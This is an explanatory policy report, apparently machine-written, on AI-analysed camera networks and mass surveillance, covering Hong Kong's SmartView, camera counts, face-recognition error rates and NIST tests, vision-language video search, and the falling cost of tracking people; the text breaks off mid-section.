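# AI-Analysed Camera Networks and Mass Surveillance: Regulating Deployment or Technology

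## Cameras, recognition software and the terms of the debate

A camera network is a set of surveillance cameras, whoever owns them, whose footage an operator can watch or search through one system. For most of the history of closed-circuit television (CCTV), these networks could do little with footage that no officer had time to watch. Video analytics is software that detects, classifies, tracks or describes what appears in video. It removes much of that limit because it can pick one face out of a crowd, log the number plate of every passing car and find clips that match a typed description. Police forces use it to look for suspects and missing people, and they could use it equally well to look for everyone who attended a demonstration.

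Lawmakers who want to allow searches for missing people but prevent searches for demonstrators have two broad options. They can regulate deployment by setting rules on who may use an AI-analysed camera network, on whom and for what purpose. Or they can restrict the technology itself by limiting who may develop, make, sell or own it. Comparing these options requires knowing what a network consists of, who owns its parts and what "mass surveillance" means, since people use that phrase for very different things.

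### The parts of a network

A network needs cameras, storage, analytics, a watchlist or database to compare the footage with, and an operator who decides what to search for and acts on the results. Hong Kong's SmartView is a convenient example because the police there have described most of these parts to the press.

Hong Kong police have installed more than 10,000 cameras and aim for about 60,000 by 2028, according to The Standard's *Police to add AI facial recognition to Smart View CCTV system* (2026). In November 2026 they added face recognition, which compares a numerical description of a face with stored ones to find or confirm an identity. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) also mentions crowd monitoring and number-plate reading. For a live search, officers load a watchlist of the people or vehicles the system should look for. The police give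 the example of a missing elderly person whose family supplies a recent photograph. An officer of inspector rank or above must authorise the use of recognition, according to The Star's *Hong Kong police to enable AI facial recognition on CCTV network* (2026).

SmartView deletes ordinary video after about a month, but the police may keep data from the recognition software for up to 180 days, according to *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (2026), a digest of Hong Kong press coverage. Officers can therefore still establish when and where a person they searched for passed a camera, long after the video has been deleted. As of 8 November, press reports had not made clear whether the 180-day data cover only the people searched for or everyone who walked past. The police also told reporters that they lack the computing power to run recognition on every camera at once, so they direct it to chosen ones. This limit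 is budgetary rather than legal, and it loosens as analysis gets cheaper.

An agency can also replace one part and keep the rest. Some Chinese agencies are keeping their old cameras and replacing only the servers behind them with machines that analyse video locally, according to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises Financial Times reporting. Because the cameras stay the same, passers-by would not notice the change.

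### Who owns the cameras, and how many there are

SmartView will soon also connect to cameras that the police do not own. The first shopping malls to be connected belong to a private developer and two public housing bodies. Until now, officers who wanted a mall's footage had to go there and request it. *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* explains that they will be able to retrieve it from the office once the mall is connected.

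Mixed ownership of this kind is normal. In the United States, shops and other businesses have the most cameras, while in China city surveillance is the largest category, according to Security Sales & Integration's *U.S. Security Camera Penetration Rate Rivals China's, Report Says* (2019). British garages, shopping centres and car parks run their own plate readers, according to the College of Policing. These cameras record the number plate, time and place of every passing vehicle. Households add doorbell cameras and dashcams.

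Fraser Sampson, formerly the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, thinks this changes what there is to regulate. He told Walker (2025), in *The evolution of surveillance technology*, that the main concern is no longer where the police put their own cameras but "what they choose to do with the images from everyone else's camera". *Policing, AI and the New Surveillance Relationship* (Sampson, 2025) argues that surveillance, which used to rely on images of citizens, increasingly depends on images that citizens supply. After a serious incident, most forces now begin by asking the public for recordings. New South Wales has gone further with a tool that lets people calling the emergency number stream video straight to the police. Yet Britain's statutory surveillance camera code covers cameras that the police and local authorities operate, and does not mention footage that citizens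 hand over. Sampson sits on the board of a company that sells face recognition to retailers, so he is not a neutral source, but the code's wording supports him on this point. A law that governed only where the police may put up cameras would leave out much of the footage they search.

It is hard to say how many cameras exist. The most quoted figures come from the research firm IHS Markit, which put China at 349 million cameras in 2018, up from 210 million in 2015, and the United States at 70 million, up from 47 million. The two countries were close per head, with one camera for every 4.1 people in China and one for every 4.6 in the United States. The firm forecast 567 million and 85 million for 2021. A more recent estimate, which Chinascope repeats, puts China above 700 million, with nearly 80 million in its ten most heavily watched cities. The rival firm IDC forecast 2.76 billion cameras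 in China by 2022, which Song reported in *IDC predicts China to have 2.76 billion surveillance cameras by 2022* alongside a figure of about 30 million for the United States. IDC's forecast would have meant roughly two cameras for every person in China, and it is so far from the other estimates that it deserves little weight.

The estimates vary partly because these firms do not count installed cameras directly. IHS Markit's *Video Surveillance Installed Base Report* (2019) builds on annual shipments, which the firm has tracked since 2004, so its total depends on how long cameras are assumed to stay in service. US buyers purchased 15.4 million cameras in 2024, according to Security World Market's *US video surveillance market on target*. At that annual rate, about 77 million would be in place if each camera lasted five years, and 154 million if each lasted ten.

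Firms also differ in which cameras they count. The IHS figures cover "professionally installed" cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Global sales of video surveillance equipment projected to surpass $20 billion*, which presumably excludes doorbell cameras that householders install themselves. Old forecasts are also still cited as if they were counts. IHS Markit expected the world to pass a billion cameras in 2021, whereas ABI Research's *New Advancements in AI and Edge Computing Energize Commercial Video Surveillance Market* (2023) forecasts 1.2 billion for 2030. The growth of the 2010s is a poor guide to later growth, because China's video surveillance market has contracted three years running, most recently by 9.6%, according to Omdia's *The global video surveillance market shows divergent growth amid technological transformation*. The evidence supports only rough estimates of several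 hundred million cameras in China and several tens of millions in the United States.

### Identifying, tracking and categorising

Software can analyse a person on video in several ways, and laws often treat them differently. The European Union's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, has the most careful vocabulary for them. Biometric identification means comparing someone's physical or behavioural features with those of people in a database to establish who the person is. Verification is a narrower, one-to-one check that someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone or a passport gate performs. Biometric categorisation assigns people to groups based on such features. One police tender in the Chinese city of Datong, for instance, lists cameras that register gender, posture and clothing.

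Tracking, which the Act does not define, means following the same person or car from one camera to the next. A system can follow a man across a city all afternoon without knowing his name, and the operator learns who he is only when he gets home. Searches by description are also hard to classify. The newest cameras from Hikvision, the Chinese manufacturer, let officers type a query such as "a woman in a red hat". Because a hat is not a feature of anyone's body, a rule about biometric data may not cover that search, even though it returns a list of real women and where they were. All of these functions make mistakes, at rates that depend heavily on image quality.

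Recognition systems also differ in timing. Live recognition compares people with a watchlist as they pass a camera. EU law calls this "real-time remote biometric identification", and its definition covers short delays so that operators cannot avoid the rules by holding video back for a few minutes. Retrospective recognition searches recorded images for an identity after the event. For example, police might run a stadium's footage against a database after somebody throws a flare at a football match, which is similar to an example the European Commission gives.

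Live recognition gets most of the public attention, because it involves vans, signs and arrests in the street. Sampson compares it to spearfishing and argues that the system in effect does not see bystanders who are off the watchlist. He calls retrospective recognition "much more widespread and probably much more intrusive". There is a good reason to agree with him. A live search can only find people whom somebody had already decided to look for, while a retrospective search can take any face chosen today and look for it in everything still in storage.

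### What counts as mass surveillance

*Mass surveillance*, by the campaign group Privacy International, describes systems that collect, analyse or generate data on large or indefinite numbers of people, rather than only on individuals under reasonable suspicion. Butler's *#MeAndMyRights* contrasts this with ordinary police work, where officers have evidence against particular suspects before they tap a phone or put a camera outside a house. A workable definition of mass surveillance is therefore the collection or analysis of information on a whole population, or a large part of it, without prior suspicion of the individuals.

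Some governments would remove the word "collecting". After Edward Snowden's disclosures about the interception of communications, Human Rights Watch (2014) objected that officials had relabelled the practice "bulk collection" and treated it as harmless in itself. For cameras, the officials' position had some merit when officers had to search footage themselves, because footage that nobody would ever watch did little harm. That position is much weaker once software can search all the stored footage on request, so this report keeps the word.

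Privacy International also holds that mass surveillance is inherently unnecessary and disproportionate. That judgement is better left out of the definition, because including it would settle in advance whether any particular case was justified. The rest of the definition can be tested against three cases.

A shop camera that records over its own footage every few days is not mass surveillance. It films people whom nobody suspects of anything, but not very many of them, and it keeps the footage only if there is a theft. Ten thousand such cameras connected to one search tool would be mass surveillance, even if the cameras themselves were unchanged. The definition applies to networks, regardless of who owns each camera.

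Suppose that police use every camera in a city for one day to find a known kidnapper. They suspect one person, but the software has to examine the face of everyone who goes outdoors. Read literally, the definition of mass surveillance covers this search. That reading seems right, even if it is uncomfortable, because the same equipment could find anyone else whose photograph an officer loaded the next morning. One can still approve of the search because it has a named target and a time limit, and, if the police discard the faces that do not match, for that reason too. All of these conditions depend on how the police use the software.

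A standing record of every car's movements is the clearest case, and Britain has something close to it. Its cameras send over 100 million plate reads a day to national systems, which store them for a year, according to *National ANPR Service*, the official data protection assessment. That comes to more than 36 billion records at any one time, nearly all about drivers under no suspicion. The assessment describes the system as possibly the largest of its type in the world. A minister put the number of camera locations at 12,076 in the Home Office's *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (2026).

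How much a plate reader network reveals about drivers depends largely on how long the operator keeps the data. A scan that the system checks against a list of stolen cars and then deletes reveals almost nothing, whereas a year of scans shows where a driver sleeps, works and worships. The American company Flock Safety has more than 120,000 plate readers making roughly 20 billion scans a month, according to Washington Post figures cited by the campaign group Young Americans for Liberty. In August 2026 Flock began advising police to keep the data for seven days instead of 30, as Watford (2026) reported. If every agency followed the advice, the store would shrink from about 20 billion scans to fewer than 5 billion, but it would still be a standing record of drivers' movements. ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* quotes the company's concession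 that about 90% of searches already fell within a week of collection, which means the other three weeks of data on everyone's movements had served about a tenth of the searches.

### Five points at which law can act

A law can regulate such a system at the stage of research, manufacture and sale, purchase, deployment, or use of the resulting data.

Lawmakers mostly leave research alone. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, for example, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Controls on manufacture and sale are more common. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that several of the Act's prohibitions apply to placing a system on the market as well as to using it. The United States banned video surveillance equipment from Hikvision and other Chinese brands in 2022 on national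 security grounds, and the EU favours trade controls on surveillance technology.

Congress has barred federal agencies from buying from Hikvision and its competitor Dahua. The ban did not apply to local governments, and at least 100 American communities bought Chinese surveillance technology, according to IAPP's *Local governments purchase Chinese surveillance technology, raising privacy concerns*. Local politicians can also restrict purchasing themselves, as the council of Harrisonburg, Virginia, did in July 2026 when it voted 4–0 to end its contract with Flock.

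The EU's general ban on live recognition by police in public places applies to deployment of the software, so a company may still build it and sell it for other purposes.

A last set of rules covers the resulting data. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, must document a justification for every plate search, and they delete the data after 30 days unless an investigation needs it, according to the City of Raleigh's *How Does Raleigh Use Flock Cameras?*. Such rules can fail without much notice. An English court ruled in 2012 that the police were unlawfully keeping custody photographs of people without convictions. Sampson writes that the police still hold many of these photographs, saying that their database cannot delete in bulk, and that some have ended up on face recognition watchlists.

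A technology restriction is a limit on researching, making, selling, exporting or possessing a capability, whatever its use. A deployment rule is a law on who may operate a system, where, on whom, for what purpose and with what safeguards, including limits on what happens to the data afterwards.

Purchase controls can be technology restrictions or deployment rules. A law against anyone owning face recognition software would be a technology restriction, while a requirement that a police force get its council's consent before buying works much like a deployment rule. The federal bar on Hikvision is neither, strictly speaking, because an agency can get the same capability from another supplier. Rules on product design can also be hard to classify. Genetec, a security software company, does not let customers search video for subjective terms such as "suspicious". A statute requiring every vendor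 to do the same would bind manufacturers, but its whole purpose would be to control what operators do.

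## How software turns video into identities and searchable records

Video analytics software turns footage into searchable records, such as names, number plates, routes through a city and descriptions of what people were doing. Face recognition is the best measured of its functions, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests vendors' software and publishes the results. There is much less evidence of how well software can follow people by their clothes or search footage using ordinary words.

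### From a face in the frame to a score

Face recognition software first detects the faces in a video frame. It then aligns each face by rotating and scaling the cropped image until the eyes and mouth are in standard positions. A neural network converts the aligned image into a list of numbers called a vector, template or embedding. To judge whether two pictures show the same person, the software computes a similarity score from their vectors. It reports a match if the score reaches a threshold the system's owner has chosen.

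Developers train the network on pairs of photographs. They adjust its parameters, typically tens of millions, so that two pictures of the same person score higher and pictures of different people score lower, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains. The network learns a general way of describing faces, so it can compare people who never appeared in its training data. An officer can therefore add someone to a watchlist with one photograph, without retraining the network.

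A live system's software measures every bystander's face, then deletes the resulting vector if someone has configured it to. Sampson's remark that a live system does not see bystanders is therefore true only of what the operator receives.

Similarity scores are not probabilities, and each developer uses its own scale. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk by one of NIST's testers, gives the scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 Idemia algorithm scored the pair at 6,803.72 and a 2025 Paravision algorithm scored it at 0.4118, both strong matches. A 2014 NEC algorithm gave 0.562, a failed match. A score threshold set in law would therefore have no consistent meaning across products, or even across versions of the same product, so the law would have to set an error rate instead.

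### Searching for one face among many

Verification compares a face with a single stored record. Identification is a one-to-many search, in which the software compares the face (the "probe") with every entry in a gallery. The gallery might hold a few hundred photographs of banned gamblers or millions from driving licences. One-to-many search is harder because the software has to give a low score to every wrong person in the gallery, and each extra entry adds another chance of a false match.

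After a crime, investigators often search without a threshold. The software ranks the gallery by similarity and returns the top candidates for a person to examine, even if the culprit is not in the gallery. A name at the top of the list therefore does not mean the software has recognised anybody. Live recognition cannot work like this, since it would send officers a list of suspects for every passer-by. It needs a threshold high enough that almost nobody sets off an alert.

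Human review of the candidates is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on hard cases, which a reviewer may be unable to correct. Very large galleries make errors even harder to spot, because the wrong candidate is whichever of several million people looks most like the culprit, and an officer comparing the two pictures will naturally find a resemblance. Several wrongful arrests in the United States began with a bad match of this kind.

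### Two error rates and one threshold

Testers run separate searches for people who are in the gallery and people who are not. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) defines an error rate for each type of search.

**False negative identification rate (FNIR)** = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person at or above the threshold ÷ all searches for people in the gallery

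**False positive identification rate (FPIR)** = searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone at or above the threshold ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery

FNIR is the miss rate and FPIR is the false alarm rate. With the same software and pictures, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite. Owners usually choose a false alarm rate they can tolerate, based for instance on how many alerts their staff have time to check, and accept the resulting miss rate.

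The false alarm rate also depends on the length of the list. Suppose that any two different people have a small chance of matching, called the false match rate (FMR), and that the gallery holds N people. Then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is very close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Grother applies this to a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and software that confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons. The chance of a false alarm is 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000 per visitor. If 10,000 people visit the casino in a day, five of them will match a cheat by mistake.

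A list ten times as long would produce ten times as many false alarms, unless the casino raised the threshold and missed more real cheats. Some algorithms adjust their scores to keep the false-alarm rate roughly constant as the list grows. A legal cap on the size of a watchlist limits how many people the police may look for, and it usually also reduces the number of strangers they stop by mistake.

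### What NIST's tests have found

Matching mugshots is close to a solved problem. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in every mugshot category in NIST's August 2026 results, including a search of 12 million identities, and that it cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry. The company's announcements include no error rates, but earlier rounds indicate the scale. In 2023 its software matched 99.88% correctly in the 12-million category, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* reported that in March 2025 the developer in eleventh place put the right person first in 99.93% of searches comparing webcam pictures with 1.6 million mugshots. That test set no minimum score for a match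 and counted only searches for people who were in the gallery, so it does not measure false alarms.

The software can identify people from photographs that aren't neat portraits. Grother put a 2004 picture of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people and searched it with ten algorithms. Photographs of him in shadow, in full profile and with his head pitched at 55 degrees all brought up the right entry first, with a high score. A few other photographs failed. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a vendor's talk at a NIST conference, reports that several algorithms had a success rate of about 95% when searching profile mugshots against a gallery of 1.6 million. Those mugshots, though, show people standing still in front of a decent camera.

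NIST's video tests are a better guide to street cameras. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) compared the best algorithm of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*. According to NIST's account of the first round, *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, the people filmed did not pose and were mostly unaware of the cameras. The table gives the share of people in the gallery whom the software missed when the threshold was set to allow a fixed number of false positives.

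| Setting | Gallery size | Hours of footage | False positives | Best miss rate, 2015 | Best miss rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boarding gate | 48,000 | 0.3 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 0.8 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 133 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 48 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Video journalism | 935 | 12 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

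Face recognition has improved greatly on moving people, and claims that it does not work on them rely on old evidence. Even so, the 5% miss rate on the concourse is far worse than the mugshot results, although the gallery was hundreds of times smaller than the largest mugshot gallery. The software missed one in five people in the news footage, where heads are often turned and the reference pictures are also taken in uncontrolled conditions.

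Results will probably be worse on an ordinary street. The concourse footage came from ten professional cameras and featured only 50 actors, so the 5% figure is based on few people. NIST did not test whether algorithms can detect someone who is trying to evade them. The table also shows the best of 31 algorithms from 11 developers, and a city may own an older or cheaper one.

Street cameras usually hang well above head height, so they film faces from above. They may also be far away, and their owners often compress the video heavily to save storage. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) added footage with low resolution, outdoor light, steep camera angles and distances of 300 metres or more to cover such conditions. Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres, even through turbulent air, but accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.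 The people in that part of the test were cooperating, and the cameras had long lenses. Video has an advantage over a single photograph because the software can choose among many frames and needs only one good one.

Poor images can cause false matches as well as misses. Grother shows a face of only 32 by 24 pixels getting a high score against a different person, and also reports that false matches increase as heads turn away from the camera. This matters especially for retrospective searches, because investigators have to work with whatever the nearest camera recorded. Requiring a minimum image quality would prevent some of these errors before anyone looks at a candidate list.

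### Differences by race, sex and age

False match rates tend to be higher for women than for men, for East Asian and African people than for Europeans, and for the old and the very young. Grother writes that NIST reported this in 2019 and still finds it in most of the algorithms it tests, although the size of the gaps varies widely between products.

False match rates can differ greatly between demographic groups. With one threshold for everybody, a 2023 algorithm from Innovatrics wrongly matched two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 200 for two Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and about one in 72 for two Nigerian women over 65. The algorithm met its advertised false match rate for some people but exceeded it by a factor of hundreds for others.

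False positive rates also differ widely between groups in one-to-many searches. In an example from NIST's December 2025 guide, the rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. These searches compared good visa-style photographs with medium-quality border photographs. NIST warns that the ratios depend partly on who is in the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A rough correction for group size, assuming that most false matches happen within a group and rise in proportion to its size, lowers the East Asian ratio from 200 to about 60 and raises the West African one from 19 to about 50.

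Grother uses a calculation to show how such differences affect a watchlist. In the example, a gallery holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 people from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. The system searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the gallery. For simplicity, the calculation assumes no false matches between groups. The first group gets 200 false positives and the second gets 8, so the first group gets 96% of the errors although it makes up only a fifth of the gallery and half of the searches.

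Unbalanced training data is one cause of these gaps. Some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits this explanation. The Federation of American Scientists thinks better data would narrow the gaps but not close them, because other causes are harder to control. It also expects the gaps to be larger on surveillance footage than in benchmarks, though harder to measure.

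Setting a separate threshold for each group is impractical because the system usually cannot tell which group the person in the picture belongs to. An operator can raise the threshold for everyone, switch to an algorithm with smaller gaps between groups, or change who is on the list and where the cameras are. The choice of list and camera locations affects the outcome even if the software stays the same.

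### How many false alerts a crowd produces

In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people walk past a live facial recognition camera, and five of them are on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of listed people and raises one false alert per 5,000 faces. On average, it produces 4.5 true alerts and 2 false ones, so about seven in ten alerts are correct, which a police force could reasonably call useful.

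Now suppose a city runs the same software on its whole network and scans 10 million faces a day. It will get about 2,000 false alerts. Even if the software remains equally accurate, whether officers can still trust an alert depends on how many of the people scanned are listed. If the proportion stays at five in 10,000, there will be 4,500 true alerts and the share of correct alerts will not change. If the police are looking for only five people in the entire city, and each passes a camera once, there will be an average of 4.5 true alerts among 2,000 false ones, and an officer who responds to an alert will almost always stop the wrong person.

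In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's system with a watchlist of 10,000 and measured an 89% detection rate and one false alert per 6,000 passers-by. At those rates, our crowd of 10,000 would produce about 4.5 true alerts and 1.7 false ones, and 10 million scans would produce about 1,700 false alerts.

The force has reported a much lower rate of false alerts on the street. In the year to September 2025 it scanned just over three million faces and counted ten false alerts, or about 0.03 per crowd of 10,000 and 30 per 10 million scans. A higher threshold could account for part of the improvement, but it would also increase the number of misses. The force cannot count misses on the street because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert, so its false-alert figures measure only part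 of the system's accuracy.

The gap between 30 and 1,700 false alerts also makes it hard to judge face recognition in general. The number of strangers the police stop depends heavily on the threshold, the watchlist and the camera position, all of which the operator controls.

### Number plates, clothing and gait

Number plates are easier to identify because governments design them to be legible and unique. The software finds the plate in the frame, straightens it and reads the characters one by one. Many units have an infrared lamp so that reflective plates stand out at night. The result is a short line of text, so the system can check it against a watchlist within moments and find the plate's past locations with an ordinary database query.

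Number-plate readers usually misread plates because of dirt, odd angles or characters that look alike, such as 8 and B. Britain's cameras make 100 million reads a day, so even a hypothetical error rate of one in a thousand would add 100,000 wrong records daily. A correct reading can also mislead, because it identifies the vehicle rather than the driver, and criminals sometimes copy another car's plates.

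Software can also follow a person whose face is never visible, which engineers call re-identification. It works like face recognition, except that the network converts a picture of the whole body into a vector that reflects clothing, build and items such as a rucksack. When somebody leaves one camera's view, the software compares this vector with those of people who appear on nearby cameras soon afterwards and links the closest match. The method fails if the person takes off a coat, or if the street is full of people in the same uniform. Gait recognition tries to avoid this problem by analysing how the outline of a body moves over many frames. It can work at distances where a face is too blurred to recognise, but shoes, heavy bags and the angle of the camera all change how a person's walk looks.

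NIST left re-identification, gait and clothing out of its 2024 video test, so there are no figures for them comparable to those for faces. Errors accumulate along a route, however. If each handover from one camera to the next were right 95% of the time (again an invented figure), the whole route across eleven cameras, with ten handovers, would be right only about 60% of the time.

These methods reveal much more in combination. If someone hides their face from 30 cameras but looks up at one more, the software can put a name to their entire route. A single false match also attaches a stranger's name to an afternoon of someone else's movements. Rules that apply only when software recognises a face would leave most of the record unregulated.

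### Asking questions of stored footage

For all the systems described so far, someone must decide in advance what the software should recognise. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, removes that requirement. One part of the model converts a frame into vectors, and a connecting layer passes these to a language model along with the user's question. An officer can then ask about anything they can describe in a sentence, without an engineer having to train a new detector.

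Some search tools compute a vector for every clip as it arrives, using a model that places pictures and captions in the same mathematical space. When an officer types "woman in a red hat", the tool converts the words into a vector and returns the clips whose vectors are closest to it. The search is fast because most of the computation is already done. Asking a full vision-language model about each frame is slower, but it can answer questions such as whether two people are fighting.

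In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of the slower type for police investigators. Two members of the team work for the Italian company CY4GATE. Their software takes one frame per second from a video and prompts the model with a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" It uses three wordings of each question, in increasing complexity. If the model answers yes with enough confidence, the software saves the frame for an officer to review, with a link to the original video. It also logs the time, the question and the answer, so that someone can later check why the system picked out a frame.

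The team tried four open models of about 7 billion parameters each, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They used 950 surveillance videos of 13 types of incident, about 34 hours of footage, and 50 videos of ordinary scenes. Since the collection has labels only for whole videos, not individual frames, the researchers marked the frames in which the incident was visible in 65 of the crime videos. The table shows how often each model answered yes, averaged over the three wordings and before any filtering by confidence.

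| Model | Frames showing the incident | Other frames in the crime videos | Frames in ordinary videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% | 42% |

InstructBLIP flags nearly every frame, relevant or not, so it is useless for narrowing down footage. Qwen2.5-VL is the only one of the four models that an investigator could sensibly use, though it misses three-quarters of the relevant frames. Those misses matter less than the figure suggests because an incident usually lasts for many frames, and an officer needs only one of them to know where to look.

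Cavasin and colleagues also emphasise that Qwen2.5-VL flagged something in 67% of the crime videos and cut review time by 85%. However, a video counts towards the 67% if the model flagged any frame, whether or not that frame showed the crime. The 85% compares the model's processing time with the length of the footage. The researchers did not time human reviewers, who would still have to look at the flagged frames and would never see the incidents the model missed.

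Some of those incidents were serious. Qwen2.5-VL flagged at least one frame in 87% of the videos of fights and robberies, but in only 33% of those showing abuse and 23% of those showing shootings. The researchers do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that a shot lasts a fraction of a second, while the system samples one frame per second. It also analyses each frame separately, so it cannot detect that a person standing in one frame is lying on the ground in the next. Other systems group frames into clips before querying the model. One such system, CPVAD, needed 5,340 queries for a collection that would otherwise have taken 146,449.

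The wording of a question also affected the results. When the team asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the incident, the model returned "uncertain" for 80% of the frames, and the software treated these answers as no. Two officers who phrase the same question differently could therefore get different results from the same footage. The confidence values do not solve this, because they rank a model's answers without giving the probability that an answer is right.

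All four models are small and, by late 2026, old. Current models would very probably find more of the incidents, so the hit rates in the table are best read as a minimum. False flags are a harder problem, because their number grows with the number of cameras. At one frame per second, a camera delivers 86,400 frames a day. If Qwen2.5-VL flagged 0.07% of them, as it did in the ordinary videos, one question would produce about 60 false flags per camera per day. A network of 10,000 cameras, roughly what Hong Kong has now, would produce about 600,000 a day. Many would be neighbouring frames of the same moment, and sorting by confidence would shorten the list further, but a police force that ran such a question all day would still need a large staff or a better model to check the results.

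## How cheap analysis makes mass surveillance affordable

Police in most democracies have long been free to watch anyone in a public place, but they seldom watched anyone for long because officers are expensive and have other work to do. Some lawyers and technologists conclude that this expense protected people more than any statute did. In a 2012 case about police who had tracked a car by GPS for 28 days, US Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". The legal scholar Harry Surden calls such protections structural privacy rights. Because they were never enacted as law, they can disappear without a legislature repealing them.

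### The price of following one person

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) calculates what the FBI would spend to follow a suspect by different methods. An agent cost about $131,000 a year in pay and benefits, or $50 an hour. Following someone covertly takes about five agents, positioned so that one of them can take over whichever way the suspect turns. A beeper, a radio transmitter that a pursuing car can pick up from a few miles away, cuts the team to two. A GPS device needs nobody in the field between installation and removal. Those two tasks take four hours of staff time in total, and the device has a $40 monthly fee, so tracking a suspect costs $240 whether it lasts a day or four weeks.

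| Method | Cost per hour over one day | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $275 | $184,800 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $250 | $168,000 |
| One car with a beeper | $113 | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device | $10 | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $5.21 | $1.19 | $800 |
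| Phone location from Sprint | $1.25 | $0.04 | $30 |

The five cars cost 770 times as much as the GPS device over 28 days and about 28 times as much over a single day. IAPP's *Tracking equipment keeps getting cheaper, study finds* quotes the single-day ratio from Soltani.

Bankston and Soltani derive a rule of thumb for American courts from these figures. If a new technique costs a tenth as much as the one it replaces, or less, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and constitutional limits on searches should apply. The beeper doesn't meet this threshold, because the five cars cost only about two and a half times as much. GPS does, because it costs far less than a tenth as much as the cars.

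Bankston and Soltani admit that their threshold, a tenfold drop in cost, is somewhat arbitrary. A bigger problem is that costs can fall gradually. If three successive techniques each cut the cost by a factor of five, none would reach the threshold, although the last would cost 1/125 as much as the method the police started with. Bankston and Soltani partly avoid this by putting GPS and phone tracking in one generation and comparing both with the beeper. A court would then have to decide where one generation ends and the next begins, which is hard for AI models that vendors replace every few months.

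The FBI had about 3,000 GPS trackers in operation when the Supreme Court ruled in 2012. Bankston and Soltani point out that following that many people in person would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the 13,785 the bureau had. This understates the gap, because it assumes the same five agents follow each suspect day and night. If agents had worked the 50-hour weeks that Bankston and Soltani use to calculate pay, the FBI would have needed about 50,000.

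Bankston and Soltani leave out the costs of equipment and of reviewing the results. Leaving out the cost of review hardly matters for GPS, since a tracker produces a short list of coordinates, but review is most of the cost of camera surveillance. A camera can film all day for almost nothing, but until recently an agency had to pay someone to watch the footage to learn what was on it.

### The staff East Germany needed

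A government willing to pay can watch a whole population with human labour alone. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, published on Windows on Theory, the OpenAI computer scientist Boaz Barak, writing in a personal capacity, gives the example of East Germany, where one percent of the population informed for the secret police, the Stasi, in addition to its full-time staff.

Barak's figure is slightly low. By 1988 the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the agency in charge of its files. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts East Germany's population at 16 million, so informers made up about 1.2% of it. With the full-time staff included, one resident in 57 worked for the Stasi.

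With the Stasi's ratio of full-time staff to population, the United States, which has roughly 340 million people, would need about 1.9 million officers. At the FBI pay that Bankston and Soltani use, they would cost around $250 billion a year, excluding payments to informers. This comparison is crude because the Stasi also spied abroad and guarded government buildings. Cameras also could not do all of its domestic work, since a street camera records only who enters a building and would miss a joke told in a kitchen, which an informer could report.

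Barak is at least as worried about obedience as about cost. Human secret police may leak documents or refuse an order, and the KGB repeatedly purged its own ranks to keep them loyal. AI systems could do the same work for whoever controls their training or instructions, without leaking or disobeying. He adds that AI could also make governments easier to oversee, though he thinks building such protections is urgent. A camera network would still need engineers and administrators who might talk to a journalist, but far fewer than 280,000 of them.

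### Patel's estimate for every camera in America

In March 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to have AI watch every camera in the United States. He was writing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he argues that some forms of mass surveillance are already legal but have been impractical because no agency had the staff to monitor every feed.

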